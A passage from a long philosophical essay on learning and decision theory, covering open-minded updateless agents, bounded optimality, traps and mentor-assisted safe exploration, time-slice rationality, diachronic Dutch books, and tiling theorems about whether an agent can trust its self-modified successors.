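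To her surprise, it keeps going. She then thinks for the first time of a crazy predictor, one that keeps going whatever her policy is. A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores this thought and crashes. An *open-minded* one asks what prior probability it should have given to crazy predictors at the start, and then follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If Alice's answer is *p*, keeping going is worth −10*p* and being ready to swerve is worth −1, so she swerves if *p* is above 0.1.

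She doesn't update *p* on the fact that the predictor has kept going. If she did, she would almost certainly swerve, and every normal predictor could exploit her. She revises only what she thinks her starting point should have been.

An open-minded agent can still be exploited. If *p* is 0.5, a normal predictor can foresee that if it keeps going, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1 against an opponent that would have swerved for a closed-minded driver. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both best by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the first property, and I think they are right, because an agent that protects itself by ignoring new possibilities will crash whenever one of them is real. But they leave open how an agent should assign a prior to a possibility it has just discovered, and their theory takes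 a method for doing so as an input.

### Choosing an act, a policy or a program

The researcher Cole Wyeth distinguishes three levels at which a theory can define the best choice. An action theory, such as CDT, defines the best act. A policy theory, such as UDT, defines the best policy when the environment may respond to the policy itself. An agent theory defines the best way to build a physical agent, including the computation it has to carry out.

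A policy specifies what to do after every history, but not how a physical agent works it out. Suppose the woman has a twenty-day season and an autopilot that decides where to fish. The autopilot could look up each decision in a table, but if it goes to the headland every day, there are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible histories by the last morning, and the table would need a row for each. Under her prior of two fixed chances, a second autopilot could make the same decisions by counting the full and empty loads it has caught there and calculating from those two numbers and the date. Both autopilots follow the same policy, but only the second needs to learn anything, and it needs far less memory.

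Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, make the program the object of choice. If a machine *M* can run any program in a finite set L, then the bounded-optimal program for environment *E* is the *l* in L that maximises

V(l, M, E)

the value of what happens when *M* runs *l* in *E*. They contrast this with a standard that requires only that a program eventually find the right act. A chess program could meet that standard and take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move.

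One of their illustrations is an automated mail sorter. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has a quick routine that reads an address in one second and is right 70% of the time, and a slow one that takes three seconds and is right 95% of the time. The time available for each letter is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten seconds, and the machine doesn't know it in advance. The quick routine alone sorts 63% of letters correctly, and the slow one alone about 67%. A program that runs the quick routine first, then replaces its answer if the slow one finishes, sorts 78% correctly. For a letter that allows three and a half seconds, running only the slow routine would have been better, but that doesn't make the program a bad one, because the standard applies to its performance across all letters. The standard therefore allows for individual mistakes without any reference to learning.

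Bounded optimality is the most plausible form of the static reply for agents with limited computing power. The designer makes one choice, and if the best program for the machine is one that learns, the agent will learn. The agent doesn't have to compare policies itself, so the objection that it could never finish comparing them no longer applies. But someone still has to compare the programs and specify the environment, or a range of environments with probabilities. A human designer is also an embedded agent, with limited computing power and a prior that may leave out the truth. Russell and Subramanian themselves begin to consider how an agent could learn a bounded-optimal configuration from experience.

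A single choice of policy can explain everything a learner does, as it did for the woman's two days, if the chooser has a prior that includes the truth, an account of what each policy leads to, and unlimited computation. Without these, the best policy or program may still exist, and it may well be one that learns. But that doesn't explain how a limited agent or designer could find it, or how either could come to consider possibilities that their first prior left out.

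## What can a theory of learning say about choices that come once or cannot be undone?

The woman with the boat can risk trying the headland, because on a poor day there she loses one day's catch. If rocks there could sink her boat, she might lose every later day's catch as well. Learning by trial also requires later chances to use the lesson, and some choices come only once.

### Two doors

An agent must go through one of two doors. One leads to a room where it receives a reward of 1 each round, and the other leads to a room where it receives nothing. The agent can't leave either room, so the second is a trap, a state that permanently lowers the reward an agent can obtain. The agent has no evidence about which door leads to which room.

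Whatever rule the agent follows, it picks the left door with some probability *p*. It has seen nothing that differs between the two possible worlds, so *p* is the same in both. Over *T* rounds, its prospects are:

| World | Probability of entering the trap | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| The left door leads to the trap | p | pT |
| The right door leads to the trap | 1 − p | (1 − p)T |

The two probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one world the agent gets stuck in the poor room with probability 1/2 or more. Its average regret in that world is at least 1/2 per round however long it lives, so no rule has an average regret that tends to zero in both worlds. Tossing a coin makes the two probabilities equal, and any other rule does worse in one of the worlds. If the poor room had a door back, the agent would lose only a round or two.

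Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar pair of worlds to show that a guarantee of low regret needs a further assumption. Most such guarantees assume either that there are no traps or that someone resets the learner periodically. Kosoy adds that learners designed for low regret in a wide range of environments will eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

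A weaker standard, called asymptotic optimality, requires only that the agent eventually does as well as it can from its current situation. It does not penalize any past mistake. An agent in the poor room meets this standard at once, since nothing it could do there would earn more.

### Why a curious agent comes to grief

Even this forgiving standard, asymptotic optimality, is dangerous to meet. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, under one assumption about the world it is actually in, be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

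They measure the agent's prospects by a weighted average of its future rewards, which lies between 0 and 1 and gives the distant future little weight. Let V(h) be this value under the agent's policy after history *h*, and V\*(h) the highest value any policy could have from there. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities,

V\*(h) − V(h) → 0 with probability 1

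as the history grows. The assumption about the actual world is that it contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings a value approaching 1.

Suppose this world has a lever, which the agent has pulled ten times without benefit. The agent can't rule out a world that has looked the same so far, but where an eleventh pull brings the maximum reward forever. That world is also computable, so the guarantee covers it. If the agent never pulled the lever again, it would keep getting less than the available value of 1 in that world, and the guarantee would be false. So it must pull an eleventh time, then a twelfth by the same reasoning, and so on without end. The proof has to exclude heaven because an agent already close to the maximum would lose almost nothing by ignoring the lever.

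The same argument applies to any computable plan that the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to carry out. If each pull of the lever has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 300 pulls is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and its chance of surviving an endless series of pulls is zero.

The agent can avoid destruction only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without those opportunities incapacitated. They grant that the word would not suit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot that could no longer destroy itself would have lost most of its ordinary abilities.

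The theorem doesn't give a date, so an agent might meet the standard and still last a very long time. It also doesn't apply to agents without the guarantee, such as AIXI, whose prior can lead it to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent with two acts. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives nothing until some unknown round and 1 from then on, and the agent thinks this round is as likely to never come as to come. Under their prior and discounting, trying the second act once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if it tries again in round 100 and gets nothing, it puts the chance that the act will ever give a reward at only 1 in 103. A further try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent should stop.

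If the act becomes rewarding in round 150, this agent will never find out. Cohen and colleagues think stopping is reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

### Assuming the danger away, or knowing about it beforehand

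Much of learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out traps. Cohen and colleagues argue that this differs from other simplifying assumptions because a learner that relies on it has no reason to avoid a trap and may fail completely when it meets one. Methods built on simplified assumptions often still do fairly well when those assumptions are slightly wrong. For example, a method that expects noise to follow a bell curve usually loses only a little accuracy if the noise doesn't.

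Practising in a simulator makes mistakes harmless, but it prepares a learner for the real task only if the simulator includes whatever makes that task dangerous. Kosoy mentions spacecraft, surgery and rescue work as cases where a simulator may leave this out.

The agent can instead start with a prior that some acts are dangerous. If the agent at the two doors starts out 90% sure that the left door leads to the trap, it goes right. This ruins it if the trap is actually on the right, so the prior helps only if it rests on real knowledge. Kosoy thinks agents can't avoid traps without some prior knowledge. For any task that people can already do, someone has this knowledge, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. She therefore prefers to let the agent get it from a person as needed.

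### Asking for help

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent may in each round either act for itself or hand the choice to an adviser, then watch what the adviser does and what follows. The adviser must satisfy two conditions:

- It never takes an act that lowers the reward obtainable in the long run.
- In every state, it has at least some small probability of taking an act that is best in the long run.

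Suppose a machine has three levers. A gives a reward of 0.4, B gives 0.6, and C permanently breaks the machine. The adviser picks between A and B at random. Once the agent has seen the adviser pull both, it knows they are safe, so it can compare them and settle on B. It then gets 0.6 a round, while the adviser averages 0.5. The agent avoids C because the adviser never pulls it. The second condition ensures that the agent loses little reward through this caution, since the adviser would eventually have pulled C if it were the best lever.

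Kosoy's algorithm starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser, and drops any that become very improbable. At intervals, it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It takes an act itself only if the adviser might take the same act under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser.

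If the agent cares about roughly *T* rounds, its total regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4) and its number of delegations in proportion to T^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a million rounds would give a regret of about 32,000 and about 32 delegations. The constants get much larger as the list of hypotheses grows, and the list has to include the true hypothesis, which embedded agents can seldom count on.

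Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that can learn in any computable environment. It explores only by deferring to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit it does at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring. Mentee must start with a prior that gives the true environment some probability, and running it exactly would take unlimited computing power.

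Both schemes rely on the mentor to demonstrate safe acts. A mentor who only watched and vetoed dangerous acts would interfere less, but would have to recognise the danger in time. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid some dangerous sequences of acts only because they would never think of them. Such a person can demonstrate safe acts and still fail to see the danger when a machine begins one of these sequences.

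### Similar cases

A learner that never meets exactly the same situation twice can't ask about each one. It has to apply what the mentor did in one situation to others like it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, state the assumption this requires. Let μ(x, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after taking act *a* in situation *x*, and let m(x) be the mentor's act in that situation. Then for any two situations *x* and *y*,

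|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(y))| ≤ L × (distance between x and y)

for some constant *L*. In other words, doing in one situation what the mentor would do in a very similar one adds very little risk.

Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks for help tends to zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a mentor who never would. Their proof divides situations into many small regions, where the agent can't use the right act in one region to work out the right act in another. It has to guess in regions where it has never asked for help. Each wrong guess adds only a slight risk, but 5,000 wrong guesses at 0.1% each leave the agent with less than a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

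The result changes if the mentor's way of choosing is regular enough that an agent could learn it in a world without catastrophes. The agent can then follow an ordinary learning algorithm most of the time. Before taking an act the algorithm proposes, it compares its situation with the earlier ones in which it asked for help and the mentor took that act, and if none is similar, it asks again. The algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity test limits how bad each one can be. As the number of rounds grows, the total extra risk and the rate of asking both tend to zero.

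Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. They measure the agent's regret against a mentor that starts from the same state and follows its own path, so the regret includes any reward the agent loses by falling into a trap the mentor avoids. Both the regret and the number of questions the agent asks grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

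But the number of questions may grow only slightly more slowly than the number of rounds, T. The bound on questions is proportional to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where *n* is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Over a million rounds, again leaving constants aside, this allows about 32,000 questions if *n* is 1. If *n* is 10, it allows about 530,000, so the agent may still ask questions in more than half of the rounds.

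The guarantee also depends on measuring similarity correctly. The 2025 paper gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared the spots by size alone would treat a dangerous case as familiar. The agent must be able to tell when a situation is unfamiliar, though it doesn't need to know the right measure in full.

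These results are the best answer so far to the problem of the two doors, where a single question to a mentor is enough. But part of the problem remains, because the mentor must somehow have found out which door is safe.

### Practice without physical experience

An agent that gets only one try could also gain experience from practice problems of the kind Demski proposed. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can play many games in their head before playing a real one. Similarly, an agent could test its methods of reasoning on problems it can check by calculation, including purely mathematical ones, and apply what it learns to the real problem.

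A theorist can assess such an agent only by treating the single problem as one of a sequence, since nobody can expect a learner to do well in any particular case. Demski adopts Jack Gallagher's condition that the agent itself should not be given the sequence. Deciding which problems resemble the present one is a large part of solving it, and a designer who supplied the sequence would already have done that part.

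Kosoy doubted that agents need formal logic for this. She also pointed out that an agent must have had some experience of the world to learn the rules of chess. But she saw merit in the general idea and sketched her own version, which she called half-baked. In it, a learner can run programs on a computer. Suppose a few observations show that some part of the world behaves like a certain very slow program. The learner could use its spare time to discover that a faster program gives the same results, and could then predict that part of the world in time to act.

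Practice of this kind can make up for a lack of computation, but not for a lack of evidence. A chess player can work out that a move loses the queen, because this follows from the rules and the position. The agent at the two doors can't work out where the trap is, because both worlds are consistent with everything it could calculate. Reasoning about other doors would help only if the agent had some evidence about how builders of such rooms tend to arrange them.

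### The last meeting with a predictor

Newcomb's problem has no trap, but an agent might face it only once, or for the last time. Kosoy and Demski disagreed about such cases in the comments on Finnveden's essay, assuming a predictor with much less computing power than the agent.

Suppose first that the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's past choices, and that the meetings are so far apart that a dollar at the next one is worth a twentieth of a cent to the agent today. Let *x* be the amount in the large box at the first meeting. Always taking one box is worth about x + 500 to the agent, since the million at the second meeting is worth only $500 now. Always taking both is worth about x + 1,000. As we saw, Kosoy thinks that such an agent should take both, because it prefers the money now.

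Demski replied that the agent won't be content with this for long. At the second meeting it finds the large box empty and wishes it were the kind of agent that predictably takes one box. Even at the first meeting, it would like to commit to taking one box at the second, if the predictor could see the commitment. Without a commitment, it will take both. People who discount the near future too steeply also make plans that they later want to abandon, so the agent's only fault could be the way it discounts. Demski found this somewhat plausible, but he thought there was also a fault unrelated to discounting, which is that the agent can imagine the strategy of taking one box and regret not having followed it. He thought that a proper definition of this kind of regret would lead a learner to take one box, but he didn't supply the definition.

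In his next case, the agent knows that this is the last problem of the kind it will ever face. Taking both boxes can't hurt it later, so it tends to take both. Even a weak predictor can foresee this and leave the large box empty. The agent then gets $1,000, while an agent that predictably takes only the large box gets $1,000,000.

The loss may spread to earlier meetings. If the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes at the last meeting whatever happens before, taking one box at the second-to-last meeting gains the agent nothing at the last. The same is true of each earlier meeting, back to the first. With ten meetings, the agent earns $10,000 instead of $10 million. This reasoning fails if the predictor always predicts that the agent will repeat its previous choice, because taking one box at the ninth meeting would fill the large box at the tenth.

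Kosoy doubted that a predictor could be both much weaker than the agent and reliable at their first meeting, since the agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite. Demski agreed that the agent could do this but saw no reason why it would want to. Kosoy also joked about a "predictor" made of one line of code that always defects, with a comment claiming that it defects only because it knows the other player will. Demski accepted that some predictors are too weak for an agent to care about.

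He also conceded that if nothing the agent does or thinks can affect the first prediction, an impatient agent should take both boxes. If the predictor can follow the agent's thinking before it fills the box, the agent can do better by deciding early to take only one box. Kosoy found this reasonable and sketched how an agent could learn to do it over repeated meetings. Even under CDT, the agent should decide early if it thinks of doing so in time and can keep to the decision, because an early decision affects what the predictor does. Before a last meeting, the agent would need to have learned this from earlier meetings or practice problems.

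### A verdict for a single case

A static theory gives an answer to each of these problems even if the agent has never faced a similar door or predictor before. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the left door leads to the trap, and the good room is worth 100 to it in all. The left door is then worth 70 and the right door 30, so it should go left. If someone offers to sell it the location of the trap, the agent should be willing to pay up to 30 before choosing. CDT and EDT also give their usual answers when the agent meets a predictor for the last time.

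However, these verdicts take the agent's probabilities as given. If it had put the chance at 1%, it would have given up no more than 1 for the answer and might have entered the trap. Like the woman who never tries the headland, it would have made no mistake by the static standard. For the verdict to be useful, the agent's beliefs must already fit a case it has never faced, and it can only have formed those beliefs from other cases it considers relevant.

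Even a verdict on a single choice is hard to obtain for an agent with limited computing power, as Demski acknowledged in his discussion with Wentworth. A realistic static theory would have to cover an agent that lacks both evidence and time to think. Demski said that attempts to analyse a single choice made without enough time to think had proved quite challenging. He knew of nothing close to an ordinary Bayesian prior that could do for single choices what logical induction does for beliefs over time.

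He also attached a condition, "if nothing kills us", to his claim that a limited agent can move in the right direction over time, and he said he would like guarantees against catastrophic mistakes. He had at times treated one-shot rationality for a limited agent as the harder problem because theories of learning mostly describe the long run.

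## What makes many choices over time the choices of one agent?

When we say that a learner has improved, we treat its early mistakes and later successes as the work of one agent. A fisherwoman who judges the weather well today has learned from losing her nets only if she is, in some sense that matters, the same person who lost them. Some philosophers deny that this connection to her past self affects what she ought to believe or do.

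### Rationality one moment at a time

In 2015, Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss defended time-slice rationality, the view that what it is rational for you to believe or do now depends only on your present state of mind. A time-slice is a person at one moment. On this view, the woman's probability of 0.2 for a storm is rational if it fits what she remembers and sees this morning, even if her probability was 0.5 yesterday. Hedden adds that she should treat her beliefs about what she will think tomorrow the same way she treats her beliefs about what other people think. This is the philosophical position closest to the static view, because a decision-point already contains everything that determines what is rational.

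One argument that rationality doesn't require people to carry their earlier beliefs forward starts from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine destroys a woman's body while scanning it, then builds two exact copies in separate rooms. Both remember her life. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one of them, both or neither. If rationality required the copies to carry forward their own earlier beliefs, we would have to settle that dispute before we could say what they should believe. But each copy should surely believe whatever her memories and surroundings support, whether or not she is the original woman.

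Another argument for time-slice rationality uses a case about memory that Frank Arntzenius published in 2003. A traveller goes to Shangri-La through the mountains if a fair coin lands heads, and by the sea if it lands tails. Guards at the gate replace every sea traveller's memory of the journey with a false memory of mountains. The coin lands heads, and while the traveller is in the mountains he is certain that it did. The guards leave his memory alone, but once he is through the gate he would remember mountains however the coin had landed, so it seems he should give heads a probability of 1/2. If he followed a rule of staying certain until he learned something new, he would wrongly remain certain of heads. Time-slice rationality avoids this mistake because his present state would be the same in either case.

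Critics such as Abelard Podgorski reply that we criticise people for how they form and revise their attitudes, as well as for the attitudes they hold at any one moment. Michael Bratman's work on planning gives a practical reason for norms that connect a person's attitudes at different times. People with limited time to think settle some questions in advance, and this helps only if they don't keep reopening them. If the woman decides on Monday to paint her hull on Thursday, she can buy the paint on Tuesday and turn down other work.

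A defender of time-slices can explain much of this without a special norm, since by Thursday the paint in the shed is a present reason to use it. A case by John Broome, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), is harder to explain this way. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are incommensurable, so neither is better and they aren't equally good. Abraham may then reasonably set out for the mountain, and at its foot he may reasonably turn back, because the two values are still incommensurable. But turning back there is worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged Isaac's trust. Each choice was permissible given his unchanging values, yet together they led to a worse outcome than one he could have had.

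Hedden compares such outcomes to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose reasonably and both do badly. Nobody concludes that either prisoner is irrational. The comparison is consistent, but it requires us to treat Abraham at home and Abraham at the mountain as two parties who share a body.

### Three ways to face a later choice

The disagreement matters in practice when an agent expects its preferences to change. Suppose the woman keeps lobsters alive in a floating cage. She can sell them to a dealer for 60 on day 10 or at the market for 100 on day 11. On day 0 she can hand the cage to a neighbour, who will take the lobsters to market whatever she says later and keep 10 of the proceeds.

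- **Day 0:** hand over the cage (90 on day 11), or keep it and choose later.
- **Day 10, if she kept it:** sell to the dealer (60 at once), or wait for the market (100 on day 11).

Suppose she values a sum A that is *d* days away at A/(1 + d). This formula discounts the future steeply, but its shape allows her preferences to reverse as time passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments suggesting that humans and other animals also discount the future in ways that make them switch from a larger, later reward to a smaller one as the smaller one gets close.

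| Outcome | Value on day 0 | Value on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer, 60 | 5.5 | 60 |
| Market, 100 | 8.3 | 50 |
| Neighbour, 90 | 7.5 | 45 |

A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes she will carry it out. She keeps the cage, intending to wait, but on day 10 she sells to the dealer for 60. A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards. She predicts that she would sell on day 10, so she rules out waiting. Selling then is worth 5.5 to her now and hiring the neighbour is worth 7.5, so she hires the neighbour and ends up with 90. Ulysses made the same kind of choice when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. A *resolute* chooser, in a sense Edward McClennen developed in 1990, keeps the cage, waits on day 10 because that was her plan, and gets 100.

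The naive chooser assumes that her later self will want what she wants now. The sophisticated chooser treats her later self as another person whose behaviour she must predict. On Hedden's view, she should reason this way. The resolute chooser treats a plan she made on day 0 as a reason on day 10. A UDT agent goes further and follows the plan it would have made, even if it never made one.

Resolute choice earns the most, but on day 10 the woman values the dealer's offer at 60 and the market's at only 50, so she can ask why an old plan should overrule what she wants now. Bratman answers that a planner should consider how she will see the matter when the plan is over. By day 12 both dates have arrived, so she will compare 100 with 60 directly and be glad she waited.

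This answer supports some resolute choices and not others. In a puzzle Gregory Kavka published in 1983, an eccentric billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You get the money before you are due to drink, and you may then change your mind. A fully resolute agent forms the intention, gets the money and drinks. On Bratman's test you should not drink, because you would regret it afterwards. But if you know this at midnight, you may be unable to form the intention. The puzzle resembles transparent Newcomb, with the billionaire's reading of your intention in place of the prediction.

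Planning can matter even when preferences stay the same. Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he prefers to move up. Yet the highest settings are agony, and there he would give up the whole fortune to be back at 0. Quinn thought the man should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. A time-slice theorist can object that the man's preferences are circular and so already at fault at each moment, but this objection doesn't settle where he should stop.

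### Trusting a later opinion

The corresponding question about belief is whether you should defer now to what you expect to think later. In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed that you should, in a principle he called Reflection:

P_now(H | P_later(H) = r) = r

Under Reflection, your probability for a claim should be 0.7 on the supposition that you will give it a probability of 0.7 tomorrow. Reflection implies Jeffrey's constraint on expected probabilities, but it also rules out the agent described earlier that expects to become certain of whatever is false.

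Suppose a man on his way to a party thinks there is a 60% chance that the ice on a lake would bear his weight. He knows that by midnight he will be drunk and will put the chance at 90%. A friend will test the ice in the morning. A bookmaker who knows only what the man knows can pay him 60 cents now for a ticket that pays $1 if the ice is strong enough, then sell it back to him at midnight for 90 cents. The man loses 30 cents whatever the friend finds. This is a diachronic Dutch book, with bets placed at different times.

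The man could avoid the loss by raising his probability to 90% before he drinks, but that would be absurd. Forgetting causes the same problem. A woman who has just eaten sole is certain of it. She expects that in a year she will put the chance that she ate sole tonight at 10%, but she shouldn't lower her confidence now.

David Christensen also observed that the bookmaker's method works on couples. If a husband gives the ice 60% and his wife gives it 90%, the bookmaker can buy from him, sell to her, and take 30 cents from the household. Nobody thinks this obliges spouses to agree about everything. So a diachronic Dutch book reveals a fault only if we already have a reason to hold one person at two times to a stricter standard than two people at one time. Van Fraassen thought we have such a reason, and compared standing behind one's future opinions to keeping one's word. Most philosophers have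 instead restricted Reflection to cases where you expect your later self to have gained information, lost none and reasoned well. But the restricted principle applies equally to anyone else in that position, so it no longer depends on that person being your later self.

The restricted principle can be made more general by asking when you should let someone else decide for you. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), which is about delegating decisions to AI systems, draws on work from 2021 to answer this. If you and another agent share values and face the same problems, you should be willing to hand over every decision exactly when you have *total trust* in its expectations. In symbols, for any quantity X and any number *t*,

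E_now[X | E_other(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

For example, on learning that the other agent expects at least 5 from some option, you should expect at least 5 from it too.

The man going to the party fails this test with respect to his later self. Suppose crossing the ice is worth 10 if it holds and −40 if it doesn't, and walking round is worth 0. Crossing is then worth −10 at a 60% chance that the ice holds, and 5 at a 90% chance. He therefore has reason to arrange a lift home so that his midnight self doesn't make the decision. If he expected instead to stay sober and drill a hole in the ice, he should leave the decision until then. He would cross only if the ice was thick enough, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

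*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* finds that when values differ, delegating every decision requires near-perfect agreement, but delegating particular kinds of decision can make sense with much less. The woman with the lobsters can let her day-10 self decide where to fish that day, since her later self will have seen the sky, but she has reason not to let that self decide about the sale.

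### Successors that know more

An agent that learns expects its later selves to know more than it does now, and an agent that can rewrite itself or build other agents may expect this even more strongly. In their survey of embedded agency, Demski and Garrabrant call the resulting problem robust delegation. The agent wants its successor to pursue its goals, but it is less capable than the successor and so can't check everything the successor will do.

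A successor may also want different things. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) considers agents that can change how they choose, or even their goals, at any moment. It proves that a designer can build an agent that is able to make any of these changes but doesn't make them. The agent has to foresee how a change would affect its later actions and judge the results by its current goals. An agent that doesn't foresee these effects resembles the naive chooser and may modify itself carelessly.

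Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the problem of trusting a mind whose acts you can't foresee. You can't predict each move of a stronger chess player, because then you could play as well as they do, but you may still be confident that they will win. This kind of trust has to rest on general facts about how the other player chooses.

Early work on the problem used formal logic and ran into a difficulty called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent acts only if it has proved that the act is safe, and is considering a successor that works the same way. It doesn't know which acts the successor will consider, so it needs to prove that whenever the successor proves an act safe, the act is safe. But by Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P" can already prove P. An agent that proved the general claim about a successor with its own axioms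 could therefore prove every act safe, including the dangerous ones. It can safely endorse only a successor with weaker axioms, and that successor could endorse only a still weaker one, so the axioms would get weaker with each generation.

The obstacle also applies to the agent's own future. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent planning to modify itself can't even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. It describes two earlier constructions of an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power, but calls them somewhat unnatural. It suggests limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, so that a new part may think but not act.

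The reflective oracles described earlier would make trust easy, because an agent could look up what its successor will do. Demski's project description, *Seeking Collaborators*, rejects this solution because a realistic agent has no such foresight. In the discussion below it, he says he has lost interest in the Löbian approach and prefers to work with probabilities, where the obstacle does not arise in the same form.

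### What the tiling theorems prove

Demski and colleagues start from "agent-moments", which are close to Hedden's time-slices. An agent-over-time is a collection of agent-moments that we group under one identity. One moment *trusts* another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance, and a set of properties *tiles* if earlier moments trust later ones to keep them. By this definition, the woman who hires the neighbour does not trust herself on day 10. CDT does not tile in Newcomb's problem, because a CDT agent that could alter itself before the prediction would change itself to take one box.

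The simplest theorem in Demski and colleagues' paper concerns the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once. Suppose a robot can solder its own circuits so that it will open the door when someone knocks. It could also make the same movements with a cold iron, leaving its circuits unchanged, and then open the door anyway. Every self-modifying policy has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without changing the agent. In a fair world, where rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent chooses everything in a single calculation and never has to trust itself at another moment.

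An agent using the older version of UDT, which chooses one response at a time, has to trust itself even when it shouldn't. In the earlier two-room button example, both copies may press A, so the agent would do better to rewire itself to press B in one of the rooms. Demski and colleagues first assume such failures away, but they admit that this amounts to assuming the trust they wanted to explain.

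Their main theorem does better. In it, a self-modification can fix only one response to one future situation. The agent knows that it will follow UDT in that situation, but not what it will then choose. An earlier version of the proof, given in an appendix, is easier to follow:

value of rewiring myself to give response *r*
= value of pretending to rewire myself, and giving *r*
≤ value of pretending, and giving the best response
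≤ value of pretending, and giving whatever response UDT selects
= value of pretending

So rewiring is never strictly better than pretending. The argument depends mostly on the fourth line, which requires the agent to value its unknown future choice at least as highly as the best response it can identify now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also doubt that a learning agent could judge a permanent change, since it could not see all the consequences in finite time.

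A second paper, *Communication & Trust*, appeared later in 2025. In *understanding trust project update* (January 2026), Demski calls it an incremental improvement. The first paper treated self-modifications as a special class of acts that always work, whereas the second allows any act to have some chance of disrupting the agent's thinking. This is closer to the situation of the man at the party, since having a drink is an ordinary act that can affect his thinking.

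In *Abram Demski*, his profile for a research mentoring programme, Demski says that he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and asks when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor stands for human scientific and philosophical progress and the other for the progress of AI. *What comes with cheap math?* reports that he and Anson Berns have been extending the results about total trust to this setting. The new results are provisional because an AI system did much of the mathematics. Demski had not read the machine-checked proofs himself, and he had several times found large gaps between what a proof claimed and what the computer had verified. The model also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and ignores self-fulfilling prophecies.

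### A shared purpose

Two moments need more than trust to be one agent, since a patient may trust a surgeon completely without becoming part of the surgeon. Demski's argument that good advice should not set an agent's decisions against one another relies on a purpose that the agent's parts share. The parts of an animal mostly don't work against one another. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats, and the heart pumps blood to the rest of the body. Demski thinks the same is true of an agent's decisions.

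He considers making this precise with Pareto optimality. Advice fails the test if some alternative is at least as good by the agent's preferences at every decision-point involved, and better at one or more of them. Hiring the neighbour fails, because the woman prefers waiting without him both on day 0 (8.3 against 7.5) and on day 10 (50 against 45). She spends 10 because her preferences at different times conflict. But selling to the dealer passes, since any other outcome would be worse by her preferences on day 10. The test therefore counts against the sophisticated solution without requiring her to be resolute.

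Demski doesn't claim that a shared purpose always favours UDT. In counterfactual mugging, an agent may care only about what happens in the actual world, so what it cares about depends on how the coin landed. After tails, such an agent can refuse to pay without going against a shared purpose. He calls this part of his account unfinished.

As Demski reports their view, Herrmann and MacAskill avoid the conflict by treating "which act is best?" and "which policy is best?" as different questions. Waiting may then be the best policy on day 0, and selling to the dealer may be the best act on day 10. A time-slice theorist can easily agree, because the woman faces the two questions at different times.

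Demski objects that nobody can follow both answers. An adviser who tells the woman on day 0 to be someone who waits, and on day 10 to sell, has wasted the first piece of advice if she is going to take the second. Herrmann and MacAskill could reply that they are evaluating acts and policies, not issuing joint instructions, and that a true evaluation need not be useful to the person it concerns. That reply is sound, but in making it they would be conceding that a theory of the best act can't by itself guide someone through a life. Demski's argument, however, applies only to moments that already share a purpose, so it can't show a person whose purposes have changed that she should care about the old ones.

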